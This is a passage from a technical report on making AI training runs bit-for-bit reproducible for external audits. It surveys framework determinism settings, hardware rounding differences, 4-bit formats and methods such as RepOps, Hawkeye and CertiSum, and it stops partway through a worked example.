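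Each of the other custom kernels gave repeatable results when tested alone, but AMD didn't test them in combination, so its recommended configuration disables them all. The configuration also switches to a simple form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens, so memory use grows with the square of the sequence length and only short sequences fit. It forces the model's router, which normally sends each token to the most suitable part of the network, to spread tokens evenly. AMD says the configuration is for checking correctness, not for real training. An auditor could not use it to replay an ordinary DeepSeek-V4 run, because it changes the computation.

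AMD has added a test that fails whenever a developer introduces a custom kernel without putting it on the list. Such a test is good practice for any developer who expects an audit.

TorchTitan, a training program from the PyTorch project, has a seed and a deterministic option among its debugging settings, both unset by default. It can also save a set of starting weights, called a seed checkpoint, that all the GPUs load so that they begin identically. For strict determinism, AMD suggests turning off TorchTitan's compiler, which is on by default.

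TorchTitan has made some progress towards layout invariance in data loading. It can now use Zephon, the data loader with elastic determinism, but the batches only stay the same if the developer doesn't change the recipe for preparing the data, according to PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026). An auditor with a smaller cluster would therefore train on the same examples as the original run, but would still get different bits when adding up the gradients.

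DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for distributed training, runs on top of PyTorch, so PyTorch's determinism switch controls the ordinary operations within each GPU. The developer still has to keep the collectives in a fixed order. Any custom kernels need separate tests, as they did in Primus.

### The cost of deterministic attention

Deterministic training of language models is slow mainly because of attention's backward pass. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DASH* that FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode reduced the throughput of this pass on NVIDIA H800 GPUs by up to 37.9 per cent compared with the ordinary mode.

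Attention's backward pass computes a gradient for each query by summing contributions from all the keys. A GPU divides the keys among its processing units, each of which computes part of the sum. In the fast mode, every unit adds its part to the shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition varies from run to run. Over ten identical passes, the largest gradient error averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the type of attention. The deterministic mode makes the units add their parts in a fixed order and produces identical gradients each time, but units that finish early have to wait.

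Qiang and colleagues argue that the waiting comes mostly from a poor schedule. Language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so some units have much less work than others. FlashAttention-3 processes queries in ascending order, which leaves units idle in every attention head (one of many parallel copies of attention in a model). The simplest version of DASH processes them in reverse, so short tasks finish first and the free units can start on the next head.

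Their model of the schedule makes the saving explicit. Suppose there are n processing units and m heads, each block of work takes time c to compute, and adding its result to the total takes time r. FlashAttention-3's causal schedule then takes about

m · n · (c + r) + (n − 1) · r,

while the reversed schedule takes about

m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2 + (n − 1) · r.

For a large number of units and heads, the second is close to half the first. The measured improvement was much smaller, at most 1.28 times the throughput of FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. The model leaves out the time units take to signal each other and the limits of their fast memory. A more elaborate schedule, which is optimal in the model, performed worse than the simple reversal on larger heads. The elaborate schedule needs about ten extra registers (the fastest storage slots) per thread, which can push the total past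 the GPU's limit. With full attention, where every token can attend to every other, DASH's optimal schedule was slightly slower than the original at the longest sequence length.

DASH recovers part of the throughput lost to determinism. If the largest slowdown and the largest improvement applied to the same case, the deterministic pass would still have about a fifth less throughput than the ordinary one (0.621 × 1.28 ≈ 0.79).

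But that pass is only part of the work in a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. A whole block ran 2 to 10 per cent faster with DASH than with the older deterministic kernel in causal models, and about 5 per cent faster on average across all the models. These numbers don't show how much slower deterministic training still is than ordinary training. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, report that the average gain matches the company's experience of training on thousands of GPUs. They also describe deterministic training as an increasingly standard practice in industry. If so, the developers best placed to offer replays may already be accepting the slowdown for their own reasons.

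They expect making the rest of the model deterministic to add little overhead. Matrix multiplications vary only when the GPU splits a single sum across several blocks, and large training batches give it enough parallel work without doing so. This would explain how a complete training step could have as little as 2 per cent overhead once attention has a good deterministic kernel.

### Updates and different machines

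The promises compare as follows when a developer turns on all the relevant settings.

| Software | Run-to-run determinism | Layout invariance | Cross-hardware reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Yes, or an error, with seeds and the general switch | No | No |
| TensorFlow | Yes, or an error, with seeds and op determinism | No | No |
| JAX on GPUs | Yes, or a failed compilation, with the XLA flag | Random numbers only | Random bits only |
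| Megatron Core | Yes, with the option and environment variables | No | No |
| TorchTitan | Yes, within PyTorch's limits | Data batches only, with Zephon | No |
| AMD's Primus | Yes, except for some model-specific kernels | No | No |

Rhyner and colleagues give an example of how results can change without layout invariance. They had an 8-billion-weight model answer 32 questions on one GPU in PyTorch's deterministic mode, always choosing the most likely next token. Repeating the test gave identical answers. When they processed the questions in batches of four with the model split over four GPUs, 7 of the 32 answers changed.

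The guarantees don't hold across software updates either. PyTorch doesn't guarantee reproducible results across releases, or even across individual changes to its code, and AMD warns that a new version of its software or of Megatron can change the numbers. The critics are right about this, but it may matter less to an audit than they suggest. An auditor who replays an old run needs the software from that run, which the developer can archive as a container image (a package of the program with all its libraries) while the rest of the company keeps updating. AMD's checklist for a reproducible run includes using a fixed image and logging the complete configuration.

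A developer who archives a container also has to record the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware, which the container doesn't include. If the software changes during a months-long run, the auditor must know at which step it changed and have both images. The developer also has to repeat the determinism tests after each update and for each new model, as the DeepSeek-V4 case shows. This is routine engineering work, but somebody has to do it before the run starts, because a developer can't make a finished run repeatable.

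A group outside NVIDIA could largely settle what the frameworks can deliver by repeating part of a large Megatron Core run, comparing hashes of the full training state, and publishing step times with deterministic mode on and off. Repeating the same part from an archived software image a few years later would show whether the guarantee lasts long enough for an audit.

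## Why the same run differs on other machines

An archived software image is enough to reproduce a run exactly only if the auditor also has the developer's type of hardware and splits the work in the same way. Otherwise, several unrelated causes can change the bits. Engineers understand most of them well and can remove many with ordinary software. The hardest to remove is the way the chips' matrix units round, which manufacturers don't document.

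### Sums inside one processor

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. When a small input doesn't fill all the processing units, the kernel may split these sums into pieces, a technique called split-K. How it splits them depends on the sizes of the matrices and the batch. Identical repeats therefore split the sums the same way, but an auditor who puts more sequences on each GPU or uses another GPU model may get a different split.

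Rhyner and colleagues found that, in PyTorch's deterministic mode, a single GPU gave different answers to 3 of 32 test questions when it processed the questions in batches of four instead of one at a time.

Attention turns comparison scores into weights by taking exponentials, which can become too large for the number format. To prevent this, the kernel first subtracts the largest score so far from each score. Whenever a later block of keys produces a larger score, the kernel rescales the totals it has already accumulated, which rounds them again. The result therefore depends on where the blocks begin and end and on the order in which the kernel processes them.

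The atomic additions in attention's backward pass, which can make identical runs differ, affect only the gradient for the queries. Qiang and colleagues explain that a single processing unit can add up the gradients for its keys and values alone. They illustrate the effect of order with 32-bit arithmetic, where (10^8 + 10^-6) − 10^8 gives 0 but (10^8 − 10^8) + 10^-6 gives the correct 10^-6. A small contribution to a gradient can be lost in the same way if it is added between two large ones that cancel. The deterministic version fixes the order of additions, but that order still depends on how the kernel divides the queries and keys.

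Auto-tuning, as in cuDNN, can change which kernel runs, but frameworks also select kernels by rules based on the hardware and the shape of the input. Since different kernels add numbers in different orders, a change of machine or batch size can change the result even without auto-tuning. Some developers prefer to keep the tuned kernels. AMD's example scripts for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, turn deterministic mode off because it disables kernels that the scripts rely on for speed.

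### Arithmetic that differs between chips

Two processors can give different results even if they add the same numbers in the same order. One reason is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once. Without it, the processor rounds the product first and then rounds the sum.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits can give two different answers for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the calculator rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001.

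Donaghy and colleagues point out that compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation when they can, with different outcomes on different types of processor. Fusion usually changes only the last digit of the result. Repeated runs of one compiled program will agree, but runs on a CPU and a GPU may not. Developers can avoid the problem by forbidding fusion everywhere, as Gensyn does.

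Machines also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. Below a certain size, floating-point formats can store numbers only with reduced precision. These numbers are called subnormals. Arithmetic with them can be slow, so some processors replace them with zero. Apple's GPUs do this, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep subnormals by default. In the 32-bit format, only numbers below about 10^-38 are affected. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the threshold is about 0.00006, and weights and gradients are often that small.

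Developers can adjust compilers and some default settings, but they can't change the arithmetic of the matrix units, the circuits that do most of the multiplication. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) shows that these units don't follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. AMD doesn't document their behaviour, so Khattak and colleagues fed several of its GPUs carefully chosen inputs and inferred the design from the outputs.

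AMD's MI100 adds products one at a time when the inputs are 32-bit numbers, two at a time in a 16-bit format called BF16, and four at a time in half precision. It rounds once per group, so the size of the group can change the result. Take the sum 1 + 2^-24 + 2^-23 in the 32-bit format, where the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^-23. Under the usual rounding rule, which sends ties to the even neighbor, rounding after each addition gives 1 + 2^-23, while adding all three terms and rounding once gives 1 + 2^-22.

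- One at a time: 1 + 2^-24 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 1. Adding 2^-23 then gives 1 + 2^-23.
- All together: the exact total lies halfway between 1 + 2^-23 and 1 + 2^-22, and the rule for ties picks 1 + 2^-22.

Khattak and colleagues found that the MI100's matrix units support subnormals in half precision, but those in the next generation of AMD chips don't. A half-precision weight of 0.00005 would therefore keep its value on the MI100 but be treated as zero on its successor. NVIDIA's designs also vary. Earlier experiments they cite found that the V100, A100 and H100 keep running totals of 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) tabulates such features for eleven NVIDIA GPUs.

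Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make the matrix units of different devices agree. But the units' rounding is regular enough to model in software. They wrote models for three AMD generations, and each matched the hardware bit for bit on 10 million sets of random inputs. The modelling has to be redone for each new chip, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, an earlier study concluded that the MI100 keeps three extra bits when it adds half-precision products, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds them without any loss. They had no access to CDNA 4, the generation of AMD GPUs that Rhyner and colleagues used.

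According to *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), the matrix units of the RTX-3060, a consumer graphics card, behave numerically like those of the A100, a data-centre GPU of the same generation. An auditor may therefore be able to use a cheaper GPU than the developer's, provided that the other causes of differences between machines are under control.

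Mathematical functions can differ too, including exponentials and logarithms, which language models use constantly. In *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024), the same code gave different results on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. In one program, a small discrepancy around a remainder function grew with each pass through a loop until the final outputs differed significantly. Sometimes only one of ten random inputs exposed a difference, so a short test can miss such cases. To make AMD and NVIDIA GPUs agree, Rhyner and colleagues had to supply their own shared versions of several functions as well as exact sums.

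### Random numbers and data order

Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed, because each has its own generator. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, changing how the program divides the work can change the draws, because the generator runs across thousands of parallel lanes and the division determines which lane draws which number.

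Drawing different random numbers changes a run much more than a rounding error does. With dropout, two runs that draw different numbers will disable different parts of the model at the first step. JAX's default generator and Gensyn's library prevent this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

In an ordinary data loader, each data-parallel worker has its own random generator, share of the files and queue of text waiting for processing, so the order of the training data changes with the number of workers. The order may also change on every run if a program uses Python's built-in hash to order files, because the hash of a piece of text normally differs from one process to the next. Gensyn uses a standard cryptographic hash instead.

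Restarting from a checkpoint can also make a run differ. Training programs usually join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of fixed length, so a window is often unfinished when the program saves a checkpoint. If the checkpoint omits that fragment, later windows will start and end at different points, and the auditor will train on different sequences from the same documents.

### Splitting the work over more processors

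Suppose a batch has four parts with gradients g1 to g4. Four GPUs in a ring add them as ((g1 + g2) + g3) + g4. Two GPUs add two parts each and then combine the totals as (g1 + g2) + (g3 + g4). Both orders are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make their results differ.

The collective library may also switch methods, as NCCL does. Training software groups gradients into buckets before sending them, and Rhyner and colleagues note that rebuilding the buckets for a new number of GPUs can change the order of addition.

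Tensor parallelism can split the sums inside a matrix multiplication across GPUs, and each GPU rounds its partial sum before the GPUs combine them. Rhyner and colleagues give an extreme case in which one partial sum is 2^24 + 1 and the other is −2^24. The 32-bit floating-point format can't represent the first, so it rounds to 2^24 and the total comes to 0 instead of 1.

Some ways of splitting a model avoid this problem. In one test, Rhyner and colleagues gave each of four GPUs complete sums to calculate, and the losses matched those from a single GPU even with the ordinary kernels.

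Context parallelism splits attention's sums over the keys into chunks. The result then depends on the chunk size and, in the backward pass, also on the order in which the chunks travel around the ring of GPUs.

Many training programs limit the size of an update by calculating the overall size of the gradient and, if it is too large, shrinking every part of the gradient by the same factor. A difference in the last bit of that size can therefore reach every weight. The same can happen when a program divides the loss by the number of tokens, because dividing each GPU's share before adding rounds differently from adding first.

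### Closed libraries and new versions

Auditors can study an open kernel to see how it adds and rounds, but with a closed one they can only compare outputs, which an update can change without notice. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (Niimi, 2026) describes an extreme case on Apple computers, where PyTorch relies on Apple's closed kernels.

On macOS 14, a batched matrix multiplication with more than 2^32 numbers in its output stopped with an error. After an upgrade to macOS 27, the same operation on the same machine finished but returned wrong values without a warning. Nine sequences of 4,096 tokens are enough to trigger the fault in a model with 32 attention heads that stores every attention score. Niimi found silent errors in all 11 PyTorch releases he tested, while the same tests on an NVIDIA A100 always gave correct results.

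This software bug is unrelated to rounding, but it matters to a scheme like Gensyn's, in which volunteers may use Macs. Two Macs with different chips produced the same 6,156 results, including the wrong ones. A volunteer who checked a program by running it twice would therefore see no problem, and could wrongly accuse an honest developer. Gensyn uses its own library for the audited operations, which gives some protection.

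The table shows what each cause does when it is the only one present.

| Cause | Run-to-run determinism | Layout invariance | Cross-hardware reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction order inside kernels | Holds | Breaks | Breaks |
| Atomic additions | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Auto-tuned kernels | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Fused or separate multiply-add | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| Numbers close to zero | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
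| Rounding in matrix units | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| Mathematical functions | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| Random generators | Holds with fixed seeds | Breaks | Breaks |
| Data order | Holds with fixed seeds | Breaks | Holds |
| Collectives | Holds if the method is fixed | Breaks | Breaks if the method changes |
| Tensor and context parallelism | Holds | Breaks if it splits sums | Holds if the layout is the same |
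| Closed libraries and new versions | Holds until an update | Can break | Breaks |

There are many causes, but most are familiar, which strengthens the case for solving the problem with a library. Critics are right that some of the causes lie in closed code and undocumented circuits. A library can work around these by replacing the vendor's kernels or restricting how it uses the matrix units, but this makes training slower.

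### How large the differences become

A hash comparison fails if two runs' results differ at all, but the size of the difference affects how much variation a tolerance check would have to allow, and whether two honest runs of the same recipe produce models that behave alike.

Researchers noticed the second problem before today's large language models existed. As Niimi recounts, Pham and colleagues (2020) repeated identical training runs and found that differences in implementation alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 per cent and accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4 per cent. Zhuang and colleagues (2021) likewise found a much larger effect on particular classes and subgroups than on overall accuracy. An average can therefore hide a substantial change in a model's accuracy for a particular group.

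Language models show similar variation after training. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the program always picks the most likely next token.

Rhyner and colleagues measured how quickly training diverges between GPUs from different manufacturers. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and on an NVIDIA GPU. Both runs used a 4-bit number format and began with identical weights, optimizer values and data. They also used the same definitions for everything except matrix multiplication and attention, so the differences must have come from those two operations.

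The losses differed from the first step onward. On educational web text, the median gap was 0.75 per cent and the largest was 13.34 per cent. On computer code, the median was 1.19 per cent and the largest was 20.10 per cent. Each step used only one sequence of 4,096 tokens, and larger batches would probably reduce the largest gaps.

They also tested layout changes on AMD hardware alone, moving a run every 40 steps from one GPU to four, then two, then four and then two again, and splitting the work differently each time. With ordinary 4-bit kernels, the run matched an uninterrupted one until the first move and diverged on the next step. The gap in the loss later reached 4.2 per cent on web text and 3.0 per cent on code. Control runs that stopped and restarted at the same points but stayed on one GPU remained identical, so the checkpoints did not cause the divergence.

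### Why 4-bit training is more sensitive

Most of the industry's experience is with BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Developers are now turning to smaller formats to save memory and time. One is MXFP4, which stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a power-of-two scale. Each number is the scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Matrix units multiply these coarse numbers and add the products in a more precise format.

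Rhyner and colleagues compared MXFP4 and BF16 by using tensor parallelism to split Qwen3-8B-Base over four GPUs instead of two and recording the next tokens it predicted. The change in GPU count altered 18 times as many predictions in MXFP4 as in BF16. They made this comparison before any training, so the differences had not built up over many steps.

Coarse rounding probably explains much of this. Suppose a difference in reduction order makes a value 2.4999 on one machine and 2.5001 on another. In MXFP4, with a scale of 1, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. In BF16, neighbouring values in this range are less than 1 per cent apart. A 4-bit format therefore turns some tiny differences into large ones, although most values are not near a boundary and round the same way on both machines.

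The groups of 32 can also change if each GPU forms them from its own slice of the data, because splitting the data differently puts some numbers in different groups, with different scales. The industry specification for MXFP4 also leaves the precision, rounding and order of the sums to the chip maker, so two compliant chips can produce different results.

4-bit products have so few digits that they can usually be added without rounding. Rhyner and colleagues calculate that 99.2 per cent of the matrix results in their web-text run would fit in a 32-bit sum without any rounding, whatever order the products are added in. This makes an exact method practical.

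In the test with 32 questions, processing them in batches of four on one GPU changed only one answer in the ordinary 4-bit version. When the experimenters also split the model over four GPUs, all 32 answers changed, compared with seven in the BF16 version. The sensitivity appears to come mostly from splitting the model, which is awkward for an auditor with a small cluster.

NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, scales numbers in groups of 16 and adds another scale for the whole table. If each GPU calculates that table-wide scale from its own slice, the result depends on how the table is split across GPUs. NVIDIA's training recipe also uses stochastic rounding, which rounds some values up or down at random so that very small updates don't always disappear, and a random transformation that spreads out unusually large values. An auditor would have to recreate all of these random choices exactly.

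Developers have good reason to adopt such formats despite the difficulties. Rhyner and colleagues report that 4-bit numbers take half the memory of 8-bit ones and at least double the speed of matrix multiplication on recent GPUs. OpenAI already distributes its gpt-oss models in MXFP4. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* presents 8-bit and 4-bit training as practical alternatives to BF16, based on runs of several hundred billion tokens. NVIDIA sells the chips, so its accuracy claims need independent confirmation, but the gains in memory and speed are large enough that many developers will try these formats. A replay method that works only in BF16 would then cover a shrinking share of new models.

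The best way to find out which causes matter most would be to replay part of a large 4-bit run on different GPUs, remove the causes one at a time, and count the mismatched values after each change. Chip makers could also end the uncertainty about how their matrix units round by publishing the rules.

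## Methods that give identical results across machines

Researchers have built three kinds of method for getting bit-for-bit identical results from different machines, and none requires chip makers to publish how their matrix units round. In the first, the trainer records how it rounded values that another machine might round differently, and the auditor copies those decisions. In the second, software makes every machine add numbers in the same order. In the third, a program doesn't round until a sum is complete, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

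### Recording the rounding decisions

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer computes each layer in a 64-bit format and rounds the output to 32 bits before passing it to the next layer. Two GPUs may round differently and produce slightly different 64-bit results, but these differences first appear in the last digits, so rounding to 32 bits usually removes them.

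Rounding doesn't make the two results identical when they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, with whole numbers standing in for 32-bit numbers, the trainer's GPU might compute 7.4998, which rounds to 7, while the auditor's computes 7.5003, which rounds to 8. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded the value down, and the auditor follows the log and also takes 7.

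The trainer can't safely log a rounding direction for every value. Suppose the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999. Both round to 7, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 6. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if the value was far enough from the rounded result, and otherwise logs "ignore". Srivastava and colleagues found that a threshold of just over a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was enough. They then tuned it for each type of layer, because results vary more between GPUs for some operations than for others.

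Tests of the method covered every possible pairing of trainer's and auditor's GPU among three NVIDIA models: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They involved training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly every time. In an unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

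Storage is the main weakness. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte, but every number that a layer produces needs an entry. After compression, the log took 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 log for one step is about as large as the model. Over the 100 passes through the data in that test, the logs would total about 7 terabytes.

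The log also grows with the amount of data in each step. The GPT-2 test used 512 tokens per step, while most steps of Open-1B used about 4.7 million. Even if Open-1B's layers were no larger than GPT-2's, the same method would produce about 166 gigabytes of log per step. Almost all of it would be useless, because the auditor in the tests needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step. Srivastava and colleagues hoped to predict which values would need correcting and log only those. When they rounded more coarsely, to 26 bits instead of 32, the auditor needed no corrections, though this isn't guaranteed to hold for other models.

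A dishonest trainer that knew which GPU the auditor would use could also abuse the log. It could find the values where the auditor would follow its decision, then try different combinations of decisions until it liked the resulting model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little freedom, since it would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

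Later methods have largely replaced this one. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that rounding errors are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits, and that the method trains in higher precision while the industry is moving to lower precision. They also criticise the size of the logs, but they attribute the 18-megabyte figure to the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. The tests used a model about a thirteenth of that size, so the storage problem is worse than they suggest. Two of the method's three inventors have since worked on Hawkeye, which needs no log.

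### One fixed order on every machine

RepDL and RepOps, two libraries of training operations, instead make all machines do the same additions in the same order. This works because much of a matrix multiplication can run in parallel without affecting the result. Each number in the output matrix C is a separate sum of K products, so a GPU can calculate thousands of these sums at once. Only the additions within a single sum need a fixed order:

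```
for every row i and column j, in any order or in parallel:
    total = 0
    for k = 1 to K, always in this order:
        total = total + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
    C[i][j] = total
```

Microsoft's RepDL was the first open-source library to give identical results across machines, according to Arun and colleagues. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) combines a fixed order of operations with correct rounding. A correctly rounded function always returns the representable number closest to the true value, with a fixed rule for ties, so all correct implementations give the same result. This removes the differences between chip makers' versions of functions such as exponentials. Rhyner and colleagues list RepDL as evaluated in 32-bit arithmetic, with no reported overhead.

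RepOps adapts the same approach to language models. Gensyn built it for Verde, a protocol for settling disputes between companies that trained the same model and got different results. The 2025 version ran on NVIDIA GPUs, used only 32-bit arithmetic and handled only single-GPU programs. Arun and colleagues chose 32 bits because NVIDIA's GPUs generally follow the floating-point standard in that format, while 16-bit support for the standard is less common.

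With a fixed order of operations, multiplying large matrices on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, took about 35 per cent longer than in PyTorch with NVIDIA's cuDNN kernels. On the RTX 3090, a consumer card, it took 60 to 70 per cent longer. The overhead was around 200 per cent for matrices with 256 rows and columns, because a fixed order leaves more of the GPU idle when there is less work to share out.

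The overhead for whole models varied even more. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67 per cent longer on a 40-gigabyte A100, but 374 per cent longer on the T4. DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, took 258 to 312 per cent longer to train. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a larger A100 took 126 per cent longer. The PyTorch baseline also used 32-bit numbers, so these figures don't include the speed a developer loses by giving up 16-bit or 4-bit training.

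The version of RepOps that Gensyn used for Open-1B covers much more hardware. Donaghy and colleagues list NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs. Where the chips behave differently, RepOps follows the least capable one, which makes the results portable but gives up features that better chips have. For example, it treats subnormals as zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do. Open-1B also used a mixture of 8-bit integers and 16-bit numbers. Rhyner and colleagues report that training with this mixture takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as BF16 training.

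EasyScale, a 2023 system that changes the number of GPUs during a run, addresses layout invariance. Rhyner and colleagues report that it gives identical results when the number of data-parallel workers changes, with less than 1 per cent overhead over non-deterministic training. When the type of GPU changes as well, they put the overhead at 236 per cent in tests on image-recognition networks. Keeping the original order of the gradient sums evidently adds much less overhead than making different GPUs calculate the same gradients. EasyScale doesn't guarantee the same result if the developer changes how the model itself is split.

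### Avoiding the matrix units

The matrix units of different chips round differently in 16-bit or smaller formats, so fixing the order of operations is not enough to give identical results. A library can instead do the sums on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which follow the floating-point standard exactly in 32-bit arithmetic.

Cooper and colleagues do this in ReproFuse, a set of kernels for running trained models. It covers linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. The weights stay in 16 bits in memory and the kernel widens them to 32 bits as it uses them. Cooper and colleagues follow four rules:

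- All arithmetic uses the standard fused multiply-add on the general-purpose cores. This needs an explicit setting in each operation, because the compiler they use otherwise sends 32-bit multiplications to the matrix units in a reduced format, even if the user has turned that format off in PyTorch.
- No kernel is tuned by timing. When they ran the same tuning search on three GPUs, all three chose the same settings for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes.
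- If a long sum has to be split into pieces, the number of pieces depends only on its length, and the kernel adds the partial sums in a fixed sequence.
- For batches of up to 64, the settings don't depend on the batch size, so a question gets the same answer whatever else is in its batch.

In all seven test cases, ReproFuse gave bit-identical outputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100, which represent three generations of NVIDIA GPU. LayerCast, an earlier method that also calculates in 32 bits but uses NVIDIA's own kernels, did not give bit-identical outputs across all three GPUs in any of the cases.

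Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. With ordinary 16-bit inference, 31 to 100 per cent of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs. ReproFuse eliminated the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, one token differed, but the final answer didn't change. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

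Tests for such differences can give false positives. The template for one of the Llama models inserts the current date into every prompt, so the inputs changed when a run continued past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6 per cent of the outputs differed in cases where the hardware had caused no difference.

ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. This is a useful gain, but it doesn't show much about the overhead of exact training. ReproFuse ran most layers faster on the L40S than on the H100, partly because it can't use the matrix units that give the H100 its main advantage. Training would also need deterministic kernels for the backward pass and for attention, which ReproFuse lacks.

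### Imitating a GPU on a CPU

All the methods so far require the developer to change how it trains. Hawkeye leaves the GPU's kernels unchanged and imitates them on a CPU afterwards. According to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), the method requires only that the auditor know which GPU did the original work.

Even a small calculation can give different results on different GPUs. In one example, an A100 and an L40S multiply the half-precision vectors (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), whose products add up to about 0.002. The A100 returns 0.0020 and the L40S returns 0. The two small products are lost to rounding if the hardware adds them while a large one is still in the total.

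Badash and colleagues use the same effect to work out the order in which a matrix unit adds. NVIDIA's units add 16 products to a running total in one instruction. The researchers choose a group of these 17 terms, give its members positive and negative values of about a million that sum to zero, and set the other terms to about a millionth. If the hardware adds up the group separately, the large values cancel and the small ones remain in the result. Otherwise, at least some of the small ones are lost. Trying every possible group reveals which terms the unit adds together first, and which partial sums it then combines.

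Other tests show how many digits the unit keeps at each stage, how it rounds, when it converts intermediate results to a standard format, and how it treats numbers very close to zero. Badash and colleagues then wrote a CPU simulator that follows the same steps. It works for NVIDIA's Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace GPUs in half precision, BF16 and an 8-bit format. Its results matched the GPU's exactly in every test, including multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

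Badash and colleagues report that the matrix units in Lovelace GPUs have the same structure as those in Ampere GPUs. But in their example, the L40S, a Lovelace GPU, and the A100, an Ampere GPU, give different results. A difference in software could be the cause, but an auditor would need to know whether it is.

Hawkeye adds practically no overhead for the developer, and it's the only method here that could check a run made with ordinary kernels. The kernels would still have to split and combine their sums in a repeatable way, though, since Hawkeye can't reproduce an order that depends on which GPU thread finishes first. The auditor would also need matching versions of attention and the mathematical functions to repeat a whole training step. A CPU is also slow at this work. Badash and colleagues note that matrix units are at least ten times as fast as even a GPU's general-purpose cores for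 some calculations. Hawkeye is therefore better suited to checking a single disputed multiplication than to replaying thousands of steps.

### Sums that no order can change

The third approach comes from scientific computing, where long sums had the same problem. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the computer has room for every digit. The libraries ReproBLAS (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen) and ExBLAS (Collange and colleagues) give floating-point sums the same property by adding in a wider form that doesn't lose digits.

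These libraries do extra work for every sum, even the many that need no rounding. Rhyner and colleagues list an estimated runtime for ReproBLAS, a CPU library, of 1.2 to 1.6 times that of ordinary sums. Matrix multiplication in ExBLAS can take up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication.

CertiSum reduces the computation needed for exact sums by using the 4-bit format MXFP4, for which the GPU's ordinary 32-bit sum is usually already exact. It checks whether the sum is guaranteed to be exact and does extra work only if it isn't.

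#### The test

Every MXFP4 number is a multiple of half its block's scale, and at most six times that scale. Because the scales are powers of two, all the numbers in a row are whole multiples of one small unit, half the smallest scale in the row. (Blocks that contain only zeros don't count.)

Let the row x have unit u and the row y have unit v. Then x_k = u · a_k and y_k = v · b_k, where a_k and b_k are whole numbers. Each product is u · v · a_k · b_k, so the whole sum is

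s = u · v · (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + … + a_K b_K).

Now add up the absolute values of the whole-number products and call the total T:

T = |a_1 b_1| + |a_2 b_2| + … + |a_K b_K|.

Suppose T is less than 2^24. A GPU may add the products in any order and grouping, but each partial total is the sum of some subset of them, so its size can't exceed T. Each total is therefore a whole number below 2^24 in size, which the 32-bit format can represent exactly. Multiplying by u · v, a power of two, only changes the exponent, and CertiSum checks separately that the exponent stays within range. Because no addition rounds, the result is the same however the GPU orders or groups the additions.

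The test has to use absolute values because positive and negative products may cancel. The final total can then be small even if an earlier partial total was large enough that it may have been rounded.

#### A small example

Take two rows of four numbers:

- x = (6, 1.5, −3, 0.5), with a scale of 1. The unit is 1/2, so a = (12, 3, −6, 1).
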